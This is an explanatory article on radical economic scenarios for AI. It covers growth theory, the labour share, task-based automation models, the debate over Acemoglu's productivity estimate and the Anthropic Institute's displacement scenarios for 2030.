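# Radical Economic Scenarios for AI: Labour Displacement, Inequality, Accelerating Growth and Human Oversight

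## Background: growth, wages and the terms of the debate

Radical economic scenarios for artificial intelligence (AI) describe what could happen to work, incomes and growth if machines became able to do most of what people now do for pay. Four challenges recur in the literature: labour displacement, extreme inequality, accelerating growth and the loss of human oversight. Each could lead to the next. If machines take over tasks faster than people find new ones, income shifts from workers to the owners of machines. People who live mainly from capital currently save a larger share of their income than wage earners, as Trammell and Korinek note in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), so that shift could pay for more machines and speed up growth. As growth speeds up, machines could produce far more output and make far more decisions than people have time to check.

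### Growth and the Kaldor facts

Output per person is a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, divided by its population. Adjusted for inflation, it is the usual measure of average living standards. In the United States it has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. The growth economist Charles Jones plots this record in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023) on a scale where equal distances mean equal percentage changes, and a straight line fits it closely. Growth was faster in some decades and slower in others, but output per person kept returning to the line.

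Small differences in the growth rate matter because growth compounds. A quantity that grows by *g* percent a year doubles in roughly 70/*g* years. At 2 percent, average income doubles in about 35 years and roughly quadruples over a 70-year life. At 15 percent, it doubles in about 5 years. After 35 years at that rate, an economy would be about 130 times its starting size.

The 15 percent figure is for growth in total GDP. It comes from the most extreme of three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) published by the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In the paper's baseline without AI, total GDP grows by 2 percent a year, with 1.67 points coming from output per worker and 0.33 from a larger labour force. Jones's 2 percent is growth per person, so the two baselines differ slightly, but the gap is tiny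 compared with 15 percent.

Output can grow because people work more, because they have more equipment, or because they get more out of both. Economists track the last of these with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output divided by labour and capital combined. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output in US private nonfarm business rose 2.6 percent in 2025 while combined inputs rose 1.7 percent. TFP grew 0.8 percent after rounding, close to its average of 0.9 percent a year since 1987. Because TFP growth is the growth in output that inputs don't account for, it includes the effects of new technology, economies of scale, the movement of resources to better uses and anything else that raises output without more inputs. Labour productivity, a more familiar measure, is output per hour worked, so it also rises when each worker gets more equipment.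 It grew 2.2 percent in 2025.

In Jones's accounting for the United States since the 1950s, TFP contributed 1.3 points of the historical 2 percent growth, rising education 0.5, and an increase in the fraction of people in work 0.2. The 1.3 is not directly comparable with the Bureau's 0.9 because it covers a longer period and because Jones measures capital relative to output, so machinery that firms add in step with rising output is not counted as a separate source of growth. Jones warns that several of these sources are temporary; education levels, for example, have nearly stopped rising. Without powerful AI, growth might therefore fall below 2 percent, which matters for any comparison that uses 2 percent as the baseline.

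In 1957, the economist Nicholas Kaldor observed that the rate of economic growth and the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, both stay roughly constant over long periods. Economists call these two regularities the Kaldor facts and have developed much of growth theory to explain them.

The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share. If the share is constant, pay rises as fast as output per worker. If output per worker doubles while the labour share falls from 60 percent to 30, average pay does not change and the whole gain goes to the owners of capital. Many disagreements about AI and wages are about whether output per worker would rise faster than the labour share would fall.

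The Kaldor facts describe the industrial era and may not last. Trammell and Korinek point out that steady exponential growth is itself a recent anomaly. World growth accelerated with the Industrial Revolution, and they see no reason to rule out another acceleration. Jones draws a more cautious lesson from the same history. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and semiconductors each automated parts of the economy, but none raised growth above its 2 percent trend. A new technology of that importance every few decades may have kept growth from falling. Jones still calls a future acceleration "distinctly possible" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

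### Measuring the labour share

Models of the US economy commonly start from a labour share of about 60 percent, as Korinek and colleagues do. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of buildings, machines, software and other assets. Official figures for the labour share in the third quarter of 2026 are lower. Workers received 53.0 percent of the output of nonfarm businesses, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the preliminary estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, according to Commerce Department figures reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

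These numbers differ because they measure different things. The Bureau's figure excludes government, nonprofit institutions and the housing services that homeowners provide to themselves, while gross domestic income includes them. Statisticians also have to decide how to split self-employed people's income between labour and capital. A plumber who owns a van, for example, earns partly a wage and partly a return on the van. Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share* cites a study by Elsby, Hobijn and Sahin that traced a third of the apparent decline in the headline US measure to the way the Bureau makes that split. Following one series over time is safer than comparing levels across several.

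Even with that caution, the second Kaldor fact looks weaker than it did in 1957. The US labour share used to recover after each dip. After it fell in the early 2000s, it stayed at about 57 percent of output, compared with 64 percent earlier, as Conversable Economist's *Declining labor share measurement and causes* (2024) describes. That fall came two decades before today's AI systems, so a record low in 2026 is not in itself evidence that AI is moving income from workers to capital.

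### Tasks, machines and substitution

Most economic models of automation divide work into tasks. Reviewing a contract is a task, and so is taking a patient's medical history. The economy's output combines a very large number of them, and each goes to whichever of labour or capital does it more cheaply. In simplified notation, the cost of performing a task once is

cost = min( *w*/*a* , *r*/*b* )

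Here *w* is the hourly wage and *a* is the number of times a worker can perform the task in an hour. For a machine, *r* is the cost of an hour's use and *b* is the number of times it performs the task in that hour.

In a hypothetical example, a lawyer who costs 120 dollars an hour reviews two contracts in that time, so each review costs 60 dollars. An AI system costs 20 dollars an hour to run but needs four hours per contract, including reruns and corrections, so each review costs 80 dollars and the lawyer keeps the work. If a better system needs only one hour, its cost per review falls to 20 dollars and the work moves to AI. The work would also move to AI without a better system if the lawyer's wage rose to 180 dollars an hour, because each human review would then cost 90 dollars, more than the slow system's 80.

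AI can change this calculation in two ways. Augmentation raises *a*, as when the lawyer gets through more contracts with an AI assistant. Automation raises *b* until the machine does the job alone. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, both add the same amount to TFP if they lower the cost of the task equally, but they differ in who gets the income. When a machine takes over a task, everything the employer used to pay in wages for it goes to capital, even if the switch saves very little. Economists call this loss of tasks displacement, and they call the creation of new tasks for people reinstatement. How the labour share changes depends heavily on the balance between the two.

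The same framework can turn assumptions about AI into an estimate of productivity across the whole economy. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI affects tasks that make up 30 percent of the wage bill by the start of 2030. It performs 40 percent of the instances of those tasks and cuts the cost of each by about 36 percent, or 0.45 in the model's logarithmic units. Labour's tasks account for 60 percent of all costs. Multiplying 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 gives 0.032, so TFP is about 3 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. A large saving on each task can produce a modest total because it applies only where AI is relevant and firms use it.

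This multiplication is an approximation, and for larger changes the result also depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage by which buyers change the ratio in which they use two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1 percent. In a bakery, butter and margarine are substitutes. If margarine halves in price, the baker replaces much of the butter with it, and margarine's share of the budget grows. Flour and oven time are complements. If flour halves in price, the baker still cannot get much more bread out of the same oven, so flour's share of the budget shrinks and the oven's grows. Economists call inputs gross substitutes when the elasticity is above one and gross complements when it is below one.

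Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, which makes tasks complements. When AI makes some tasks cheaper, spending therefore shifts toward the tasks that people still perform, which partly protects labour's share of income. The 0.5 figure is disputable because published estimates are both below and above one.

Trammell and Korinek put the separate elasticity of substitution between labour and capital as a whole at no more than one today. Because machines accumulate as the economy grows and people do not, labour is the scarce input, and lasting growth has required technology that makes each worker more productive. Trammell and Korinek reserve the term transformative AI for AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. They find that, under almost any standard assumptions, such AI would radically speed up growth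 and reduce the labour share, so neither Kaldor fact would still hold.

### Scenarios and forecasts

In a scenario, as this literature uses the term, an economist assumes something about AI and works out what would follow. A forecast also includes a claim that the assumption will come true, or an estimate of how likely it is. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. In the extreme one, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP growth then reaches 15 percent a year, workers' share of national income falls from 60 percent to 45 percent, and almost a fifth of cognitive workers have no job.

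A critic of the scenario has to show that 15 percent growth would not follow from AI doing half of all cognitive work by 2030, rather than simply call that growth rate implausible. The model may leave out something important, and Korinek and colleagues themselves list several omissions, including business cycles, financial disruption and rapid progress in robotics. Whether AI will do that much cognitive work by then is a separate question about technology and its adoption, which an economic model cannot settle.

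Economists have made this way of working explicit. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes a Stanford conference in September 2025 whose organisers asked contributors to "suspend disbelief" and assume that transformative AI already existed. Their example was a "country of geniuses in a data center", Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's phrase for millions of AI systems that match the best human minds in nearly every field. Contributors worked out the consequences for their own specialities. Korinek has also treated the date as an assumption. In work with Donghyun Suh, which he describes in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, he compared business as usual with transformative AI arriving in 5 years and in 20.

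The four challenges need not arrive together. A machine that is barely cheaper than the worker it replaces causes displacement with hardly any growth, which economists call "so-so automation". Trammell and Korinek construct an economy in which machines build more machines and growth accelerates while the labour share stays constant. They set this case aside because it requires the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in making consumer goods to be exactly one.

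### AI in late 2026

By December 2026 the strongest AI systems work as agents that plan and carry out the steps towards a user's goal with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Robots for physical work have improved more slowly. AI use has grown rapidly, but in September Korinek and colleagues found its effects on the labour market as a whole relatively muted so far. They consider the data consistent both with AI's economic effects staying small and with the economy being only at the very beginning of a much larger change.

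## Why some economists treat AI as more than an incremental technology

Economists who expect modest effects from AI usually compare it with electricity or the computer. Both are general-purpose technologies, which spread across the whole economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Syverson (2026) thinks AI is plausibly the newest one. By his figures, earlier ones raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two.

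In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) put the number of signatories at nearly 2,000. The warning is conditional, and its signatories have very different expectations. They include Daron Acemoglu of MIT, whose own estimate of AI's effect on growth is among the lowest.

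### What electricity and computers did to growth

In early twentieth-century factories, a central shaft drove the machines, so owners had to arrange them around the shaft rather than in the order of the work. Electricity changed little until the 1910s, when small motors let owners run each machine separately and lay out assembly lines. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use this history to explain why the productivity gains from electricity lagged the invention by about thirty years.

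The gains then came as a wave. In Aghion and Bunel's data, European labour productivity grew 1.8 percent a year before the First World War, 3.1 percent between 1921 and 1932, and 1.4 percent from 1933 to 1938. US growth rose from 1.4 percent to 2.2 percent during the computing boom of 1996 to 2007, then fell to 1 percent. The Depression makes the last European figure harder to interpret, but the two waves look alike. Output rises to a higher level while firms adopt the technology, and growth falls back once they have finished.

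Neither technology raised long-run US growth above 2 percent. Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, adds that many general-purpose technologies also automated parts of research, for example through better scientific instruments. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but that improvement did not change the long-run growth trend either.

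The Industrial Revolution is the precedent for more than incremental change. Korinek, writing for the NBER (the US National Bureau of Economic Research), finds the move from the Malthusian age to the industrial age particularly relevant to AI. In the Malthusian age, land was scarce, and better farming mostly increased the population rather than income per person. Income per person began its long rise once production depended less on land and more on machinery, which, unlike land, people can make. Electricity and computers changed a great deal, but workers remained the scarce input. If AI ended that scarcity, the Industrial Revolution would be a better comparison than either. But nobody can estimate how often such breaks happen from a single case.

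### Defining transformative AI and AGI

Trammell and Korinek call AI transformative if it lets machines drive growth on their own. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) instead defines it by its effect on total factor productivity, which must grow at least three to five times as fast as its historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The US average since 1987 is 0.9 percent a year, so the threshold there would be 2.7 to 4.5 percent.

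The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes what a machine can do, regardless of its economic effects. Trammell and Korinek use it for AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as skilled people. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) defines AGI more broadly as the knowledge of how to turn computing capacity (compute) into every kind of economically valuable work, including physical and social work. He writes α(ω) for the compute needed to do one unit of work of type ω, which is infinite if nobody knows how to make a machine do that work. AGI exists once α(ω) is finite for all types of work.

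AGI in Restrepo's sense could exist without being transformative, because the finite amount of compute needed to replace a worker could still be very large. If replacing a nurse took more compute than a nurse's wage could buy, hospitals would keep their nurses. Conversely, AI that fell short of AGI could still meet the productivity threshold by making radically new production methods possible.

| | General-purpose technology? | Transformative: Trammell and Korinek | Transformative: Brynjolfsson and colleagues | AGI: Restrepo |
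|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes | No, labour stayed scarce | No, the rise in growth was too small | No |
| Computer | Yes | No, labour stayed scarce | No, the rise in growth was too small | No |
| AI that does all cognitive but no physical work | Yes, once widely used | Only if physical labour does not hold back output | Depends on how fast TFP grows | No |

An AI that could do all cognitive work but no physical work is AGI by Trammell and Korinek's definition but not by Restrepo's. Whether it would also be transformative could depend on how quickly firms adopted it. In an illustrative calculation by Jones, which Conversable Economist reports, replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19 percent. Spread over ten years, that adds about 1.75 percentage points to annual growth. If all of it counted as TFP, total TFP growth would be about 2.65 percent a year, just under the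 lower threshold of 2.7 percent for transformative AI. Spread over twenty years, the gain would leave TFP growth well short of that threshold. Such an AI could also do the engineering needed for better robots, so physical work might soon be automated too.

Some technologists prefer to count the share of human tasks that AI can do. The investor Vinod Khosla has proposed a threshold of 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. In a 2024 draft of their research agenda, Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that such measures are flawed because the list of tasks changes. Machines have probably taken over more than 80 percent of what people did in 1800, and people have moved on to other work.

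### The argument in four premises

The case that AI could end the pattern of steady growth has four premises:

1. AI could come to do every task that people do.
2. An economy can use its output to build more machines, but it cannot build more workers.
3. AI can automate invention, including the invention of better AI.
4. AI will do all this cheaply enough for firms to use it.

If these hold, labour stops being the scarce input, and both Kaldor facts (steady growth and a steady labour share) could break.

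The belief that AI could do every task comes from the view that physical processes produce human skill, so other physical processes should in principle be able to reproduce it. Agrawal and colleagues recall the psychologist Daniel Kahneman telling a conference of economists in 2017 that the brain is a computer made of meat and that "there is no magic there". This argument concerns what is possible and does not include a timeline.

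Critics point to the mistakes existing systems make. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) collects evidence on both sides. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks that take experts seven hours on average, judges rated the answers of GPT 5.4, a model released in March 2026, as equal to or better than the experts' in 83 percent of cases. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that take people several days, the best system that month reached the human standard on only 4.17 percent of projects. Newer models have come out since, so neither score describes the best AI of late 2026. To refute the premise, critics would need a reason why the gap cannot close. Some researchers argue that current methods cannot close it because models generalise from experience much less well than people do and do not keep learning on the job. If they are right, AI would need new ideas, which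 could take a long time, but the premise could still be true.

Another objection is that some work needs a human being. Restrepo responds by imagining an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, never tires and has perfect information about the patient. He argues that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human. This argument is persuasive where people want a result, such as a correct diagnosis, but weaker for sport or religious services, where people are partly paying for the human performer.

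The second premise is about how quickly machines and workers can multiply. In the baseline of Korinek and colleagues the US labour force grows 0.33 percent a year. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 percent a year. More machines are of limited use while each still needs a person, just as a second truck needs a second driver. With perfect substitution, Trammell and Korinek write output as

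*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

where *K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of workers, *B* is output per worker and *A* is how many new machines one machine can build in a year. Machines and workers now add to output separately, so more machines mean more output even if the workforce never grows. There is a long way to go, however. Restrepo puts current world capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If AI needed as much computation as a brain, all the world's computers together would match only 1,000 to 100,000 people.

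A common objection is that land, energy and minerals are finite. Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income, with no clear upward trend, and that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the earth's surface as sunlight. They still expect some drag. Suppose that machines do all the work, a fixed resource such as land earns a constant share *s* of income, and the stock of machines grows in line with output. Long-run growth is then

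growth of output = growth of TFP / *s*

With a land share of 5 percent, each percentage point of total factor productivity growth gives 20 points of output growth. Today it gives about 1.5 points, because labour is in limited supply and its share of income, about two-thirds, takes the place of land's 5 percent in the formula. In this model, land stops growth from accelerating forever, but growth is still more than ten times as fast as today for the same productivity growth. If machines were a poorer substitute for land than the model assumes, growth would eventually stall.

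Automated invention would add to this, because better technology would make the machines more productive. Jones's point about scientific instruments is a serious objection, since earlier technologies automated parts of research and long-run growth stayed the same. But those tools still needed scientists. In Restrepo's model, once AI does all the essential scientific work, the pace of discovery depends on growth in compute rather than population. Experiments may still take time. Aghion and Bunel note that AI has proposed millions of new materials, which someone must still test in a laboratory. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone may not transform growth, whereas automating production would, even without automated research. The argument therefore holds without automated research, but growth would accelerate more slowly.

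That leaves cost. Trammell and Korinek argue that rising wages will eventually make machines worth using, even if the machines never get cheaper. In their model, firms start building robots that can do everything a worker does once

*K*/*L* > *p* × *α*/(1 − *α*)

where *K*/*L* is equipment per worker, *p* is the price of a robot and *α* is capital's share of income. If *α* is one third and a robot costs 1 million dollars, the threshold is 500,000 dollars of equipment per worker. An economy with 125,000 dollars per worker, growing at 2 percent a year, would reach it in about 70 years. So the premise may well be true in the long run and still tell us little about the next decade. The switch itself need not do much for growth, either. Jones and Tonetti show that when firms automate a task at the point where a machine and a worker cost the same, productivity does not change at that moment. The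 gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do.

### Acemoglu's estimate and the replies to it

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates how AI will affect productivity over ten years. He multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the cost saving, much as Korinek and colleagues do for their middle scenario. This method relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds when the savings are small. Aghion and Bunel break his calculation into four numbers and substitute their own values.

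| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, main estimate | Aghion and Bunel, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 0.199 | 0.60 | 0.185 to 0.68 |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.23 to 0.80 |
| Saving in labour costs | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Labour share in exposed tasks | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 0.7% to 12.4% |
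| Extra TFP growth per year, in points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.07 to 1.24 |

Acemoglu's first two numbers mean that AI affects less than 5 percent of the economy within ten years. The 0.23 comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time, so it assumes that AI doesn't get cheaper. The 0.27 is the average result of two experiments, one on writing documents and one on customer service. Acemoglu regards the result as a ceiling. In the abstract of his first draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he argues that early studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and that later gains will have to come from tasks where context matters and nobody can objectively measure success.

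Aghion and Bunel's main estimate is almost ten times as high as Acemoglu's. The biggest reason is that they treat 60 percent of tasks as exposed to AI, which alone triples the total. That figure comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require rather than the tasks themselves, and it isn't weighted by the tasks' value in GDP. Aghion and Bunel also assume that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, and they include an experiment in which programmers' productivity rose 56 percent, which Acemoglu had left out because its task was so narrow. As a check, they also estimate the gain if AI matched the earlier waves of electricity and computing, and get 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points of productivity growth a year.

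Other economists have used similar methods. Filippucci, Gal and Schief of the OECD estimate 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to the abstract reprinted in himaginary's *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025). *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates 0.7 to 1.8 points, using records of how people use its model Claude. Because their formulas are so similar, they disagree mostly about what AI can do and how much firms will use it.

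Acemoglu's estimates of the share of tasks exposed to AI and the saving on each now look too low, given newer evidence of what AI can do. The experiments he averaged tested chat assistants that helped people draft documents or answer customers, not agents that finish long software jobs by themselves. The 3 percent TFP gain in the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues is more than four times Acemoglu's total for a decade. However, that scenario assumes widespread use, which capability alone does not produce.

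The formula is also limited to small savings on a given list of tasks, which better inputs would not change. Aghion and Bunel leave out AI's contribution to new ideas and say their figure may be a lower bound for that reason. The essay *contra acemoglu on ai* similarly argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but sets aside the most important channels. His estimate is useful evidence about the AI of the early 2020s, but it does not test what would happen if machines could replace labour in general.

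US productivity figures do not yet show whether AI is more than an incremental technology. Syverson finds that output per hour has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. That increase is ten times Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 percentage points a year from AI, but it began when AI investment was still small, and Syverson doubts that AI alone started it. Industries that use more AI have seen somewhat larger improvements, but the link is weak and could be due to chance.

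Official statistics may also miss early gains from AI. When a firm pays staff to redesign its work around AI, statisticians count the wages as a cost but not the new way of working as an investment. Measured productivity is then too low at first and too high later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. For earlier technologies, Syverson and his co-authors found that the initial understatement could last well over a decade.

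### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that AI is a general-purpose technology but reject the idea that it is exceptional. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates invention (developing a method), innovation (building useful products with it) and diffusion (getting people to adopt them). In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms take up the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations and regulators change slowly. They also distrust exam scores as a guide to economic effects, since a model can pass a bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job.

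Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI by limiting what a system has access to, monitoring it and auditing its work, as they do with other risky technologies. They do not treat AI as an autonomous superintelligence that people must either align perfectly or lose control of. They also recommend making society resilient enough to absorb failures and adapt, instead of relying on anyone to predict them.

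*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, restates the thesis that AI is a normal technology. It says "normal" was never meant to make adapting to AI sound trivial, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had made the disagreement with the superintelligence view clear. The guide applies resilience to diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones. Its summary says that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. The guide also calls it strange that the release of a single model, GPT-5, changed readers' minds about where AI was heading.

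Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about how soon AI will have an impact and whether it will be worth using, so someone could accept it and still think the Kaldor facts will eventually stop holding. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that a gradual impact would not prove that AI is normal. The Industrial Revolution was gradual too. The comparison with electricity may also overstate the delay. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings, whereas an AI agent that can use the same email, documents and software as a human employee could start work with much less reorganisation. Reliability is a harder problem. Tawil cites Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that nearly two years of rapid progress in capability brought only modest gains in reliability. Even if a model is right 99 percent of the time, a firm may have to check everything it produces, and would then still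 need many of the people it had hoped to replace.

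## Labour displacement and how large it could be

Displacement is the loss of a task to AI, and the worker who did the task may still keep their job. Suppose ten claims clerks in an insurance office spend 30 percent of their time entering data, and software takes over the data entry. This displaces three clerks' worth of work. The office could keep all ten clerks and have them handle more claims. It could also dismiss three, who would be unemployed if they looked for work without finding it, out of the labour force if they retired or stopped looking, or employed at lower wages if they quickly took worse jobs. Or it could wait for three clerks to leave and not replace them, which would avoid dismissals but leave three fewer jobs for young applicants.

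Employment and unemployment can fall at the same time. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. Yet unemployment fell to 4 percent. The unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, and Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that the labour force shrank by 178,000 that month. Neither the job losses nor the fall in unemployment is evidence about AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that the three-month average job growth of 47,000 was enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is close to zero.

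Radiology offers good evidence that automating one task need not remove a job, although forecasts of job losses often assume that it will. Ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they do within five or ten years. Radiologists now have more than 500 approved AI imaging products, yet hospitals are short of radiologists, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with the patient's history, decide how urgent the case is, explain the result and sign the report. An ageing population also needs more scans. The example is weaker evidence about AI that could do every task in a job.

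### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

Total wages equal the value of output multiplied by the labour share. Acemoglu and Restrepo use this relationship to separate three forces that affect demand for workers. Displacement lowers the labour share because money once paid to workers for a task goes to the owners of machines instead. The productivity effect raises output because cheaper production lets people buy more, and some of what they buy still requires human work. Reinstatement raises the labour share when firms create new tasks for people.

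An economy that produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages has a labour share of 60 percent. If machines take over tasks that earned workers 6, the share drops to 54 percent. If the machines are only slightly cheaper than workers and output rises to 105, total wages fall to 56.7. Output would have to reach about 111 for total wages to return to 60. If new tasks for people restore half of the lost share, the labour share is 57 percent and output needs to reach only about 105. Total wages therefore depend on how much money the machines save and how much new work appears, so automation that saves little, known as so-so automation, is the worst kind for workers.

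Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation always lowers the labour share and may lower the demand for labour, while new tasks always raise both. They estimate that in the United States, new tasks kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987. Total wages per person grew by 2.5 percent a year over that period, according to Gunn's summary for the NBER, *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*. Between 1987 and 2017, automation displaced labour faster and the creation of new tasks slowed, so that new tasks replaced only about half of those lost. In manufacturing alone, displacement cut the demand for labour by about 30 percent. Growth in total wages per person slowed to 1.33 percent a year, partly because productivity also grew more slowly, and Gunn describes it as virtually stagnant after 2000.

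Acemoglu and Restrepo infer these tasks from changes in each industry's labour share rather than counting them directly, so they could mistake other causes of such changes, such as growing market power, for automation. We also cannot use their estimates to predict how many new tasks AI will create. People get a new task only if they do it more cheaply than a machine, so reinstatement would be small if AI learned new work as fast as firms invented it.

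### The inputs to the Anthropic Institute's model

Korinek and colleagues quantify these forces for 2030. They divide workers into two groups, with AI affecting only the tasks of the first. That group works in cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs and employ 62.4 percent of US workers. The second group is everyone else, from electricians to cooks. People who lose cognitive work must search for a new job, often in an occupation they don't know.

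The scenarios differ mainly in six inputs.

| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion: how often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain: fall in cost when AI does or assists the task | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Automation share: AI replaces the worker instead of assisting | 50% | 75% | 90% |
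| Reinstatement: new tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ease of changing occupation | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Multiplying reach by diffusion gives the share of the economy's work in which AI takes part. In the extreme scenario this is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent, compared with 12 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the modest one. Only part of this is displacement, because AI sometimes assists a worker and because new tasks replace some of the old ones:

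net displacement = reach × diffusion × automation share × (1 − reinstatement)

For the extreme scenario the formula gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 1, so workers lose 27 percent of their tasks. In the substantial scenario they lose about 7 percent and in the modest one 1 percent. The gap is wide because the formula multiplies its inputs, and Korinek and colleagues raise all of them together. How firms use AI can matter as much as how much of it they use. If AI spread as far as in the extreme scenario but firms automated only half of its uses and created one new task for every two they automated, net displacement would be 7.5 percent, close to the substantial scenario.

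Some of these values are based on data. About half of the conversations on Anthropic's consumer app, and three quarters of the use through its interface for software developers, look like automation, because the user delegates the job and the AI carries it out. The modest scenario's reinstatement ratio is Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for 1987 to 2017. The extreme scenario's ratio of zero assumes that AI creates no new work for people, which has no precedent in that period.

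The last row of the table concerns how easily jobless cognitive workers move into the other group of occupations. In normal times, they find work there at only 0.17 times the rate of that group's own jobless workers, a figure Korinek and colleagues derive from survey records of who changes occupation. They argue that the move will be harder for people whom AI displaces. Among cognitive workers who find a job after being unemployed, 28 percent of sales and office staff leave cognitive work, but only 10 percent of managers and professionals do. Estimating the number from managers and professionals alone would give about 0.09. Many people would also be searching at once for jobs that do not exist yet. These are good reasons for a number below 0.17, but they do not establish 0.04, and Korinek and colleagues accept that nobody can estimate it precisely before AI has displaced many people.

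### Results for 2030

| Outcome at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
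| Cognitive pay compared with no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other pay compared with no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the modest scenario, most people would hardly notice AI's effect on the employment figures. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, while unemployment stays at ordinary levels. In the extreme scenario, growth is faster than in any peacetime year on record in the United States. Unemployment in that scenario is higher than its annual peak of just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis, and falls within the range of 10 to 20 percent that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned of.

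AI takes over only cognitive tasks, but cognitive employment falls by much less than the share of those tasks lost. In the extreme scenario, AI takes over about 43 percent of what cognitive workers used to do, and their employment falls by 21.5 percent. The gap is mostly due to the productivity effect, since producing a third more requires more of every task that machines do not yet do, including the remaining cognitive ones.

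Pay rises for electricians and cooks because their work complements what AI does, demand for it grows with output, and displaced cognitive workers are slow to move into these jobs. The substantial and extreme scenarios differ most in the share of displaced workers who find new jobs. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by about 2.3 percent of the labour force and unemployment rises by 0.8 percentage points, so roughly two thirds of those who leave cognitive work have other jobs by 2030. In the extreme scenario, almost 13 percent of the labour force leaves cognitive work and unemployment rises by 8.1 points, so only a little over a third have found other jobs.

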